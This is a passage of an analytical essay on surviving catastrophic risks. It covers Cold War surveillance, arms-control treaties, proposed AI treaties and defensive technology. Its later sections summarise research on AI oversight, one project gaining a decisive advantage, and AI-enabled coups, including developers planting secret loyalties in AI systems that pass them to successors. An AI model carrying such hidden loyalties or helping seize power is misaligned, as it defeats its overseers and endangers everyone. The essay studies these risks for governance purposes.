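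Newspapers, courts and opposition politicians made these reforms possible, and a garrison state would have silenced them all. Even so, the reforms came only after the CIA had opened letters for 20 years and the NSA had collected telegrams for 28. The FBI had investigated the NAACP, a leading civil rights organization, for over 25 years, even though a report in the first year found that the NAACP tended to avoid communist activities.

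Secrecy helps explain the delay. During the Second World War, the government interned 120,000 Japanese Americans, who knew what was happening and could challenge it in court. But someone whose marriage ended because of an anonymous FBI letter might never learn who had sent it.

Some of the reforms did not hold. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush allowed the NSA to intercept some international communications without the court's approval. The largest changes of the 1940s remain. The president can still order a nuclear attack alone, and the CIA and the National Security Council still exist. Nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, according to research that van Buuren cites. Congress has not formally declared war since 1942. It passed a law in 1973 to limit undeclared wars, but Wills says that presidents have never followed all of it.

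The powers that survived have several features from the earlier checklist. The nuclear danger has no clear end, and a president who gave up the power to retaliate quickly might make an attack more likely. Ending the mail-opening programme carried no such risk. Wills adds that officials tell each new president how long it took to build the secret agencies and how useful they might be. A president who campaigned against some of the agencies' powers may therefore decide to keep them.

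### The same weapons under a different regime

The Soviet Union faced the same weapons, so comparing it with the United States helps show how much the threat mattered and how much depended on earlier institutions.

| Lasswell's prediction | United States during the Cold War | Soviet Union during the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Military officers rule | No, elected civilians did | No, party officials did |
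| No rival parties or independent legislature | No | Yes, until the final years |
| Duty to work and forced labour | A military draft until 1973, but no general duty to work | Yes, with much less forced labour after Stalin |
| No independent organizations | No, though the FBI disrupted some | Largely, until the final years |
| Weapons take priority over consumer goods | Only to a limited extent | Yes |

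The Soviet Union fits the predictions much better, but it already had most of these features before anyone had a nuclear weapon. Stalin's successors released most of the forced labourers while nuclear arsenals were growing. If the threat had determined how repressive the regime was, repression should have increased. Lasswell thought that rule by party officials might lead to military rule, but in the Soviet Union it never did.

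The Soviet Union's military spending may have helped to destroy it. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* says that the Soviet system overinvested in military power "to the point of systemic collapse". That fits Friedberg's argument, and also Caplan's view that totalitarian states are less secure when they have freer rivals.

The two countries were more alike in how they controlled nuclear weapons. Van Buuren cites a 2010 study that found the executive could decide to use them in every nuclear-armed state for which information was available. The threat seems to have strongly affected who could start a nuclear war, while older institutions had more influence on the rest of the political order.

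Two countries are not enough to establish this firmly. The Soviet Union had recently lost more than 20 million people in a war on its own territory, while the United States had an ocean on either side. The rivals also affected each other, since Americans could see in the Soviet Union what they wanted to avoid. Britain, France and Sweden provide some further evidence. All three remained democracies but hid the decision to pursue nuclear weapons from voters, though Sweden never built any.

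Only states can make nuclear weapons, so the survival of American democracy after 1945 is also limited reassurance that democracy would survive the effort to guard against a virus that one person could make at home.

### Whether these institutions prevented nuclear war

If the security state did nothing to prevent nuclear war, the harm it did was not necessary for survival. The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that it helped. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war from 1949 to 1991 was 1% with these institutions and would have been 2% without them. The chance of 42 years without nuclear war would be 66% in the first case and 43% in the second. Someone who began with even odds that the institutions halved the risk or had no effect should raise the probability that they halved it only to about 60%. The arsenals also created dangers, including the false alarm of 1983.

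Judging the institutions separately makes more sense. An enemy has a strong reason not to attack a country whose nuclear forces could survive and retaliate. But van Buuren notes that some strategists think even an uncertain threat of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, in which case much of the system built for a rapid response was unnecessary. Foreign intelligence probably reduced some fears. In 1961, for example, satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans believed. Loyalty checks came too late to protect the original secret of the bomb, because Soviet spies had already worked inside the Manhattan Project.

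Domestic spying has the weakest claim to have prevented nuclear war. The Church Committee found that the FBI had caught some foreign agents and that its informants had helped prevent serious violence by terrorist groups. But between 1960 and 1974 the FBI carried out over 500,000 investigations of people and groups it thought might try to overthrow the government. Prosecutors brought no cases in those years under the main laws that supposedly justified the investigations. Of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, only 1.3% led to a conviction, and about 2% gave the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, could not guarantee that its findings on the FBI were complete, because the Attorney General had denied it proper access to the files.

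On the invented figures above, the security state as a whole lowered the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War by about 23 percentage points. If such a war had a 5% chance of causing extinction, this lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 percentage point, which could justify permanently losing about 1% of the future's value. But if almost all the protection came from the nuclear forces, that protection could not justify any permanent loss from opening people's mail or trying to ruin Martin Luther King.

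## Survival through coordination and defensive technology

During the Cold War each government met the nuclear danger mostly alone and in secret, but governments can also agree to limit a danger together. Coordination here means agreement among parties that remain independent. Each keeps its own government and army, and each can stay out or leave later. Under central command, somebody at the top can force the others to obey. In collusion the parties remain independent but agree at the expense of people who have no say, as companies do when they fix prices. A treaty that coordinates its members can also be collusion if it comes at the expense of outsiders who had no say in it.

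### Three agreements

The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1967, with an American director and a great deal of Soviet vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons.

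| | Smallpox eradication | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people monitored | Cases of the disease, through house-to-house searches and rewards for reporting | Production and trade, as governments report them, and the gases in the air | Nothing routinely, though members can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Who could leave | Any country could refuse to let the teams in | Any member, after four years and with a year's notice | Any member, with three months' notice |
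| What powers remained | WHO oversight of the two laboratories that keep the virus | Members can vote to tighten the limits, and a fund helps poorer countries comply | Almost none |

The smallpox campaign was the most intrusive of the three. In South Asia some teams vaccinated people by force. But smallpox causes an obvious rash and has no animal carriers, so searchers could tell when they had finished, and the searches stopped.

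Checking compliance with the ozone treaty requires much less intrusion because CFCs spread through the atmosphere, where other countries can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. They discovered the violation by measuring the air, without searching any factories. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

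Germ weapons leave no such trace, and a plant that makes them can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, then built a secret weapons programme under cover of civilian research. Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax leak in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 gave the first detailed account of the programme. The convention posed almost no threat to anyone's freedom, but it didn't stop the largest germ weapons programme in history.

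Countries that cooperate against one danger may still be unable to trust each other about another. The Soviet government helped eradicate smallpox while it prepared to use the virus as a weapon. Eradication made that weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people.

### Owning the dangerous part

A more ambitious attempt to control a weapon without policing everyone dates from 1946, when a committee under the American official Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. The board, which was led by David Lilienthal and included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, started by looking for a good system of inspection but concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone could not work.

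Their main reason was that a country making fuel for power stations does much the same things as a country making bombs. Inspectors would therefore have to judge intentions. The board cited an estimate that guarding against theft at a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few talented people would want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognize new methods of making a bomb. The constant suspicion would also give countries a motive to cheat before their rivals did.

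The board proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and that it alone should study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and operate power stations with fuel unsuited to bombs. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a violation whatever the owner planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would only have to find the mine.

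In case the agency collapsed or a country seized its plants, Barnard and colleagues wanted the plants spread among countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead. They thought the others would have time to respond to a seizure. They had chosen this design partly for its political effects, since it reduced the need to watch individuals, left most research free and gave the agency mines and laboratories instead of an army.

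The plan had weaknesses. It relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) say in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible. The agency would also have had a monopoly on bomb research, so anyone who captured the agency would have gained a dangerous advantage. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the board deliberately said nothing about how to punish violators.

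### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, filled that gap. His version called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not have vetoed penalties against itself. It also left much of the mining and refining to private industry. The plan required an early survey of Soviet uranium but let the United States keep its bombs until a late stage.

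As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, the American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, compared the American proposal to a card game. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, demanded instead that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, at a time when only the United States had any.

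In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. Even with better drafting, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants.

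Neither side's position was completely fixed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved an offer of permanent international control with special inspection bodies, although he may have wanted to look reasonable while his scientists worked on the bomb. The commission also rejected a 1947 Soviet proposal that, according to a former French adviser writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty.

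### Whether coordination is the best route twice over

Coordination seems to have two advantages over the other routes to survival. It may improve the world as well as save it, and it may succeed mainly in worlds that were already well run.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect efforts to reduce extinction risk to have side effects that also improve the future. Some efforts promote peace directly, while narrower ones can build cooperation in a single field or make governments less afraid. For example, a network that detects new diseases early reduces the fear of bioterrorism even if no extinction-level plague ever comes. Less fearful governments are less likely to race each other to build AI. The same efforts also prevent smaller catastrophes, which could leave the survivors with worse values and more reckless governments. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these smaller catastrophes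 does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction.

They add that targeted work may reduce extinction risk more for the same resources because fewer people do it, but that its effects on peace are smaller and less certain. Past cooperation has had similarly mixed effects. The Montreal Protocol's members trusted it enough to add a new group of chemicals in 2016 to limit global warming, whereas the smallpox campaign did not restrain Soviet weapons scientists.

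In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell argues that "upstream" efforts, which begin by making people better, tend to save good worlds. The claim about well-run worlds extends this point to treaties, which might also tend to save good worlds if they work only where governments can cooperate.

This advantage is smaller than it looks. In the earlier example, half of all worlds were well run and had a 2% risk of catastrophe, while the other half had a 38% risk. Suppose governments can agree on and keep a treaty in 60% of the well-run worlds but only 10% of the badly run ones. A world with a working treaty is then 86% likely to be well run. But few well-run worlds needed the treaty, so a world that it saved is only 24% likely to be well run. Its future is worth about 5.3% of the best feasible one, compared with 1.9% for a world saved by a measure that works equally well in both kinds of world. The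 treaty would have to be nineteen times as likely to succeed in well-run worlds as in badly run ones to save equal numbers of each.

#### Agreements that protect the wrong things

Governments can cooperate without being decent. After the Napoleonic Wars, the great powers of Europe consulted each other regularly and avoided fighting one another for almost forty years. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia also agreed to act together against revolutions, and Austrian troops put one down in Naples the next year. This cooperation kept the peace for the rulers, but it meant that liberals in Naples had to defeat foreign armies as well as their own king.

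Such an agreement can weaken the protection against lasting tyranny that Caplan attributes to free neighbours. If governments promise to return each other's dissidents and censor each other's critics, people may have nowhere to flee, even with nearly two hundred independent countries.

Agreements can also preserve an unfair distribution of power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five countries as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promised never to acquire one, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, although the five still had their arsenals. The treaty may well have been worth this unfairness, since more nuclear states would mean more ways for a war to start. But countries have less reason to keep an agreement they think is unfair, and they can leave this one with three months' notice, as North Korea announced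 it would in 2003.

The freedom to leave protects countries from a treaty that turns oppressive, but it also limits what the treaty can prevent. Suppose twenty countries could each build a weapon that would kill everyone, and each has an independent 1% chance per decade of quitting the treaty that bans it. The chance that at least one will quit is 18% in a decade and 87% in a century. One country leaving the Montreal Protocol would damage the ozone layer slightly, but one country with such a weapon could end the world. A treaty banning it therefore needs a way to deal with countries that leave or never join, which makes it less voluntary.

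### Treaties to stop dangerous AI

Proposals to halt the development of superintelligent AI face this problem directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists as many as a hundred policies. Among the most demanding is a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these main rules:

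- Nobody may train an AI system using more than 10^24 computing operations, which is less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025.
- Anyone training a system with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty impossible to verify.

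Much of this resembles the 1946 plan. Advanced AI currently needs thousands of specialized chips, as a bomb needs uranium, and an unregistered data centre would be a violation whatever its owner used it for. But countries and companies would keep their chips, so inspectors would need ongoing physical access to check how people used them.

The research ban is more intrusive. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose monitoring them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Oppenheimer's board tried to make this kind of policing unnecessary. Scher's team thinks it is unavoidable because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of sixteen after two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually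 have to monitor home computers. The board didn't face this problem because no amount of research would let people make a bomb from common materials such as clay or iron.

A country that left the treaty would still be subject to its restrictions. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, and its members could then disrupt a project they considered dangerous. At first, only the two superpowers would have seats on the governing council. The ban could last for decades. Ending it would require, among other things, a strong record of solving alignment problems, but the proposal leaves the details open. The treaty meets several items on the earlier checklist for measures that are hard to reverse, notably that the danger has no clear end and that the enforcers decide when it has passed.

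Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but think the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in history. Judged only by its effect on the risk of tyranny, the treaty is worthwhile if it is more likely to prevent a permanent tyranny than to cause one. They suggest defining the authorities' powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent.

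Better hardware might reduce the intrusion by reporting how a chip is being used without revealing the owner's data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that stronger privacy tends to weaken verification, and that central control over computing could help authoritarian governments or established AI companies. It also describes a "Compute South" and a "Compute Desert", countries with little or no advanced computing power and therefore little influence over such rules. To them, a pact between the United States and China could resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members agreed not to acquire any.

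The treaty would also have to come early. If existing AI systems could automate much of AI research, limits on training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people used those systems.

### Making attacks fail

Some defences work without anyone's agreement. An air filter removes a virus whether a terrorist released it or a bat carried it, without recording who was in the room. Vaccines prepare people's immune systems before exposure to a disease. Secure software has fewer flaws for attackers to exploit, and programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that it has no flaws of a certain kind.

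Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a political programme based on such tools in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", for defensive or decentralized acceleration. Its supporters would speed up technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, provided these do not put one group in charge. His examples include air filtration, early detection of disease, secure computers and methods that help the public judge disputed claims. He argues that free societies do better where defence is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep out larger neighbours.

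If he is right, defence has some of coordination's good side effects and fewer of its dangers. Rulers cannot easily use a building's ventilation system against their opponents. Defence also requires less trust than a treaty, so it can save badly run worlds where governments would never reach an agreement. Those worlds may have worse futures, but the same technology would also protect well-run worlds.

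Buterin did not think defence would always be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that if making people legally liable for harm from AI proved too weak, governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover all machines or none, which would make it hard to shut down only a rival's. Even a programme built on decentralization might therefore include a way to shut down large AI machines worldwide.

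One can favour resilience without expecting superintelligence soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and said it must become central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on aligning the models or keeping them away from dangerous people. They also expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

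Resilience is also difficult to achieve because hospitals, water companies and governments have to change to install better defences, while an attacker may need only a computer and a laboratory. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours resilience over measures such as restricting which models companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

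#### When attack is too fast or too strong

This route could fail against an engineered virus that spreads too easily. Suppose filters halve the spread of a disease and masks halve what remains, for a total cut of 75%. If each infected person would otherwise have infected three others, they now infect 0.75 on average and the outbreak dies out. If each would have infected ten, they still infect 2.5 and the outbreak keeps growing.

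How soon a defence is available matters as much as how strong it is. If cases double every three days, a single infection could in principle become more than eight billion in 99 days. Vaccine developers hope to have a new vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat, which would be too late. But if filters and masks slowed the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about a thousand cases by then. Weak defences that are already in place can slow the spread until a stronger one is ready. They would help much less against a virus that spread unnoticed for months before making anyone ill, such as Bostrom's doomsday virus.

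Scher and colleagues make a similar point about software. People might eventually secure every important computer system, but AI may learn to attack those systems before the repairs are finished. Developers can give defenders more time by giving them access to a new model first. This works better for a web browser that updates automatically than for a pump controller that hasn't been updated in twenty years.

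Defences can encourage an attack if only one side has them. A government that had secretly vaccinated its own people would have less to fear from releasing a virus, so vaccines are safest when everybody can get them. Nuclear weapons are harder to defend against, because a defender would have to stop nearly every warhead and an attacker could build more. Planners in 1946 therefore sought to control uranium instead.

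A hostile superintelligence might be the hardest case, since it could look for weaknesses that no human defender had thought of. Filters and secure software would close some of its easiest routes of attack, but defenders would probably also need an AI of comparable ability on their side.

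## Survival through aligned AI and one actor's decisive advantage

An AI able to protect humanity from a hostile superintelligence would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it, whether a company, a government or one person. That actor might then save humanity without consulting anyone else.

### Four ways to survive AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a simple argument: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives for thousands of years, one of these claims must be false. They describe four ways this could happen:

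- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- In alignment, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- In oversight, some powerful AI does have destructive goals, but people reliably detect it and switch it off.

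A technical plateau would change the world least. Rival states and engineered viruses would remain, but nobody could build the machine police that might keep a tyranny in power forever. The barrier would lie in the technology, so it would protect the world however well or badly it was run. But it would have to rule out even human-level AI, because millions of such systems running the economy and weapons could threaten humanity. Recent progress makes this barrier less likely. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September.

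The future that follows a ban on AI research depends on how the ban came about. Leaders might ban the research because they decide it is wrong, because they want to protect an order that favours them, or because an accident persuades them. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. If a safety system stops it, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI kills everyone in 2040. If the AI destroys the city, the survivors might ban the research in time, as an emergency measure. Any such ban would have to last for thousands of years, and the strictest version Cappelen and colleagues consider might outlaw programming languages.

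Cappelen and colleagues count AI systems as aligned if they merely lack a reason to destroy humanity, perhaps because they care only about mathematics or leave to explore space. Aligned systems could also take over the world's government and let people flourish, or confine people to "a kind of wildlife refuge". Humanity can count as surviving under permanent AI political control, but not if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives. Indifferent AI might not be the final outcome, since companies would go back to work on AI they could use.

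Oversight would leave people guarding dangerous machines indefinitely. Even a 0.1% risk of failure each year adds up to a 63% risk of at least one failure over a thousand years. The overseers would also be powerful, because they could switch off any AI and so decide whose AI keeps running.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four routes as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when needed, the chance that AI destroys humanity is about 6%. Their estimates also imply which route would probably be responsible if humanity survived. The table uses three sets of estimates from the paper, including those of an "alignment fan", who has most faith in alignment, and a "cultural plateau fan", who has most faith in a ban.

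| | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI destroys humanity | 6% | 22% | 48% |
| If humanity survives, chance that it was through a technical plateau | 53% | 13% | 10% |
| Through a ban | 27% | 23% | 55% |
| Through alignment | 13% | 46% | 26% |
| Through oversight | 7% | 18% | 10% |

The moderate optimist should mostly plan for a world like today's, while the alignment fan should worry about who or what will govern alongside very powerful machines. Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that this method reverses the usual reasoning by assuming that AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could prevent it. A sceptic can reject that assumption but should still be able to say which route makes survival likely.

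### What alignment leaves undecided

Aligning an AI determines whom or what it serves, but not whether that person, institution or set of rules is good. Suppose three worlds face the doomsday virus. The first has an AI that obeys a company's chief executive, the second has one that obeys an elected parliament, and the third has one that follows a written constitution. Each AI stops the virus and everyone survives, but in the first world one person decides what the AI does next.

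MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that aligned AI would still leave the risk of a takeover by whoever controls it, as well as disputes about the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. They therefore reject the common view that everything depends on alignment because humanity will either fail to align AI and lose control forever, or succeed and use AI to solve its other problems.

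An aligned superintelligence could advise on these problems, but some decisions would come too early for it to help. An agreement to share power, for example, is easier to reach before anyone knows who will win the race. There might also be little time to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

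### How one actor could gain control

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or power large enough to let one actor dominate the world. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar explain how the first project to build AGI might gain one:

1. The project decides whom its AGI will obey. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then also control later versions.
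2. The AGI does AI research, and each version helps to build a better one. If research runs ten times as fast as before, a six-month lead is soon worth five years of progress at the old speed.
3. The project uses the resulting superintelligence to automate nearly all economic work and build an army quickly.
4. It disarms other powers, perhaps without bloodshed, or outmanoeuvres them so that they do what it wants.
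5. It uses persuasion, sabotage or force to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

The last step would protect the world from a rival's unsafe AI, but it would also leave nobody able to resist the project. The project would then be a world government in practice, without a treaty or a vote. It could still give power back, for example by publishing its model, but only if it chose to.

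MacAskill and Hadshar call these steps speculative. Progress might slow, or competitors might catch up. The project might also depend on outside chip suppliers, who could refuse to supply it. A leader that needs new chips from abroad every few months has much less control over the world than one that can make its own.

A private company is the least likely to complete the steps, because its government has an army and can monitor the company or take it over. A government is harder to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the United States could use the Defense Production Act to control the supply of materials and facilities and to compel companies to accept contracts. If the government's project used enough of those materials and facilities, nobody else could train the most advanced AI. Other countries might then threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment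 unless they received a copy of the model.

One person could also seize power from inside a company or government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and identify three main dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. Unlike some of the South Korean forces in December 2024, such systems might not hesitate.
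- A developer could build a secret loyalty into an AI. If that AI helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and armed forces might later install them without knowing.
- A small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers.

Caution about releasing models can make the third danger worse. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites reports that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wonder whether their companies can safely release some of their internal models. Withholding a model keeps it from terrorists but leaves the company as its only user. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems, which would reduce the risk of a coup without giving the models to everyone. They also recommend checking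 models for secret loyalties and training them to refuse to help with coups.

### One project or several

AI might be safer if fewer groups were racing to build it. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson ask whether Western countries should merge their efforts. Rival companies have a reason to neglect safety so they can get ahead, and a single project would remove much of that pressure. Pooling their chips might also increase the lead over China, leaving more time to pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety research would be most useful. Having fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for somebody to build a misaligned AI.

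Hadshar and Davidson question most of these benefits. China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the American model, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If the United States had created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause. Regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

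A single project would also concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise to expose misconduct or find secret loyalties, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would probably work closely with the US president. The founders could add checks and balances, but a powerful project could later ignore these more easily than it could ignore a competitor. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, though they stress that they are very uncertain.

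Whether a single AI project would be better than several depends on how bad a human dictatorship would be, as well as how likely it is. Suppose that with several projects there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 5% chance of a permanent human dictatorship, and that either would leave the future with no value. If a single project cut the takeover risk to 7%, it would be better only if it kept the dictatorship risk below 8%. If a dictatorship would instead preserve half of the future's value, that limit would rise to 11%.

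#### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill proposes a compromise in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Several democracies would own the project together, so that no single country could turn it into a dictatorship. His model is Intelsat, an international project that developed the first global satellite communications network (Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

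The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of frontier AI outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need the support of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block such a decision, and so could the United States alone.

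Other safeguards would make these rules harder to break. The founders would each hold part of an encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. Leaders of every founding country would also have switches that could shut down the data centres. These switches might stop an American takeover, but half of the data centres would be in the United States, which might disable the switches first.

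Countries outside the project would receive cheap access to AI, a share of the ownership and a promise to respect their sovereignty if they stopped training frontier models. Without these benefits, they might steal the model or bomb the data centres to avoid foreign domination.

MacAskill thinks this plan is probably better than an American government project, because other countries could restrain the United States, and more feasible than a project led by the United Nations. It would reduce racing compared with regulated private companies, but it would concentrate power more. It might also be slow and badly managed, which could let a competitor overtake it or lead to an accident. MacAskill is tentative about the plan. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about a single Western project also applies, since this project would have no Western competitor. Its main advantage is that the founders have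 reason to distrust each other.

### Whether the rescuer has a right to rule

Suppose the director of a leading AI project learns that a rival is about to release an AI that will kill everyone. Without asking permission, she uses her own AI to disable the rival's, and then every other project that might make the same mistake. Nobody dies, and she governs the world kindly and well. Her power and her good government do not settle whether her rule is legitimate, meaning whether she has the right to rule.

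John Locke held that authority comes from the consent of the governed, and nobody has consented to the director's rule. Everyone would probably have agreed to the rescue if she had had time to ask, but agreeing to be rescued is different from agreeing to be ruled by the rescuer afterwards. She also cannot treat people's staying as consent, especially under a world government, where they would have nowhere else to go. David Hume compared that argument to telling a man who was carried onto a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

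Authority could instead come from a fair procedure, such as an election that gives everyone an equal say. People who voted for the losing side can then accept a government they did not choose. The director did not go through such a procedure. An elected president who did the same would have a better claim to authority over their own country's citizens, but not over anyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power, partly because company rules were not designed for that purpose. If an AI obeys a chief executive, the company's board and shareholders may be unable to stop that person from becoming a dictator.

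The director's good results give her a stronger claim to authority. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its orders than by using their own judgment. People have reason to avoid extinction, and the director's AI may be much better than they are at preventing it. This could justify her orders about dangerous AI. It would not justify telling people how to worship or raise their children, because making their own choices in these matters may be more important than making the best ones. She would also lose her claim if she began to govern badly, but nobody could remove her.

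Necessity is the director's best defence for the rescue itself. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel without holding a vote, but may not then choose where the bus goes next. Necessity justifies only what the emergency requires, and only while the emergency lasts. But the director decides both what the emergency requires and when it is over. People will still know how to build dangerous AI next year, so she can always say that it is too soon to stop. Her defence is also weaker if her own project started the race that created the emergency.

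So she may have been right to stop the rival, and may even have authority to keep dangerous AI under control for a time, but neither gives her a general right to rule. A coalition of democracies would do better on procedure, though most of humanity would still have no vote. MacAskill admits that his nine founding countries, which together contain less than a tenth of the world's population, are unrepresentative and that the plan is unjust to most people.

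MacAskill and Hadshar defend a limited coalition partly by counting the people it represents. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. A coalition might therefore be less likely than a global democracy to become authoritarian.

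This argument is reasonable as a claim about the quality of the future, since more people would probably bring more moral views into the decisions. But it does little to justify a right to rule, because someone in Nigeria has no more say under nine foreign democracies than under one foreign dictator. Legitimacy also affects results, because countries that regard the project as illegitimate are more likely to sabotage it or build a dangerous AI of their own.

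#### Later elections and promised handovers

The director might hold a world election a year later. If she won fairly, her rule from then on would rest on a procedure and some people's consent. The vote could not give her authority for the previous year, but it might make the lack of it matter much less. For the election to be fair, voters would need to hear her critics, and her AI must not manipulate voters. Her armed machines would also have to obey the winner if she lost.

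Someone would have to decide who could vote. If people can copy digital minds cheaply, whoever makes the most copies could win any election that gives each copy a vote. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore prefer giving each country a vote with a fixed weight. This would prevent such a takeover, but the weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

A promise to hand over power is less reliable than an election. The director has a reason to make the promise before the rescue, when she needs other people's help, but nobody can make her keep it afterwards. If there is a 10% chance each year that she changes her mind or that someone less willing replaces her, a handover planned for five years later has a 59% chance of happening, and one planned for twenty years later has a 12% chance.

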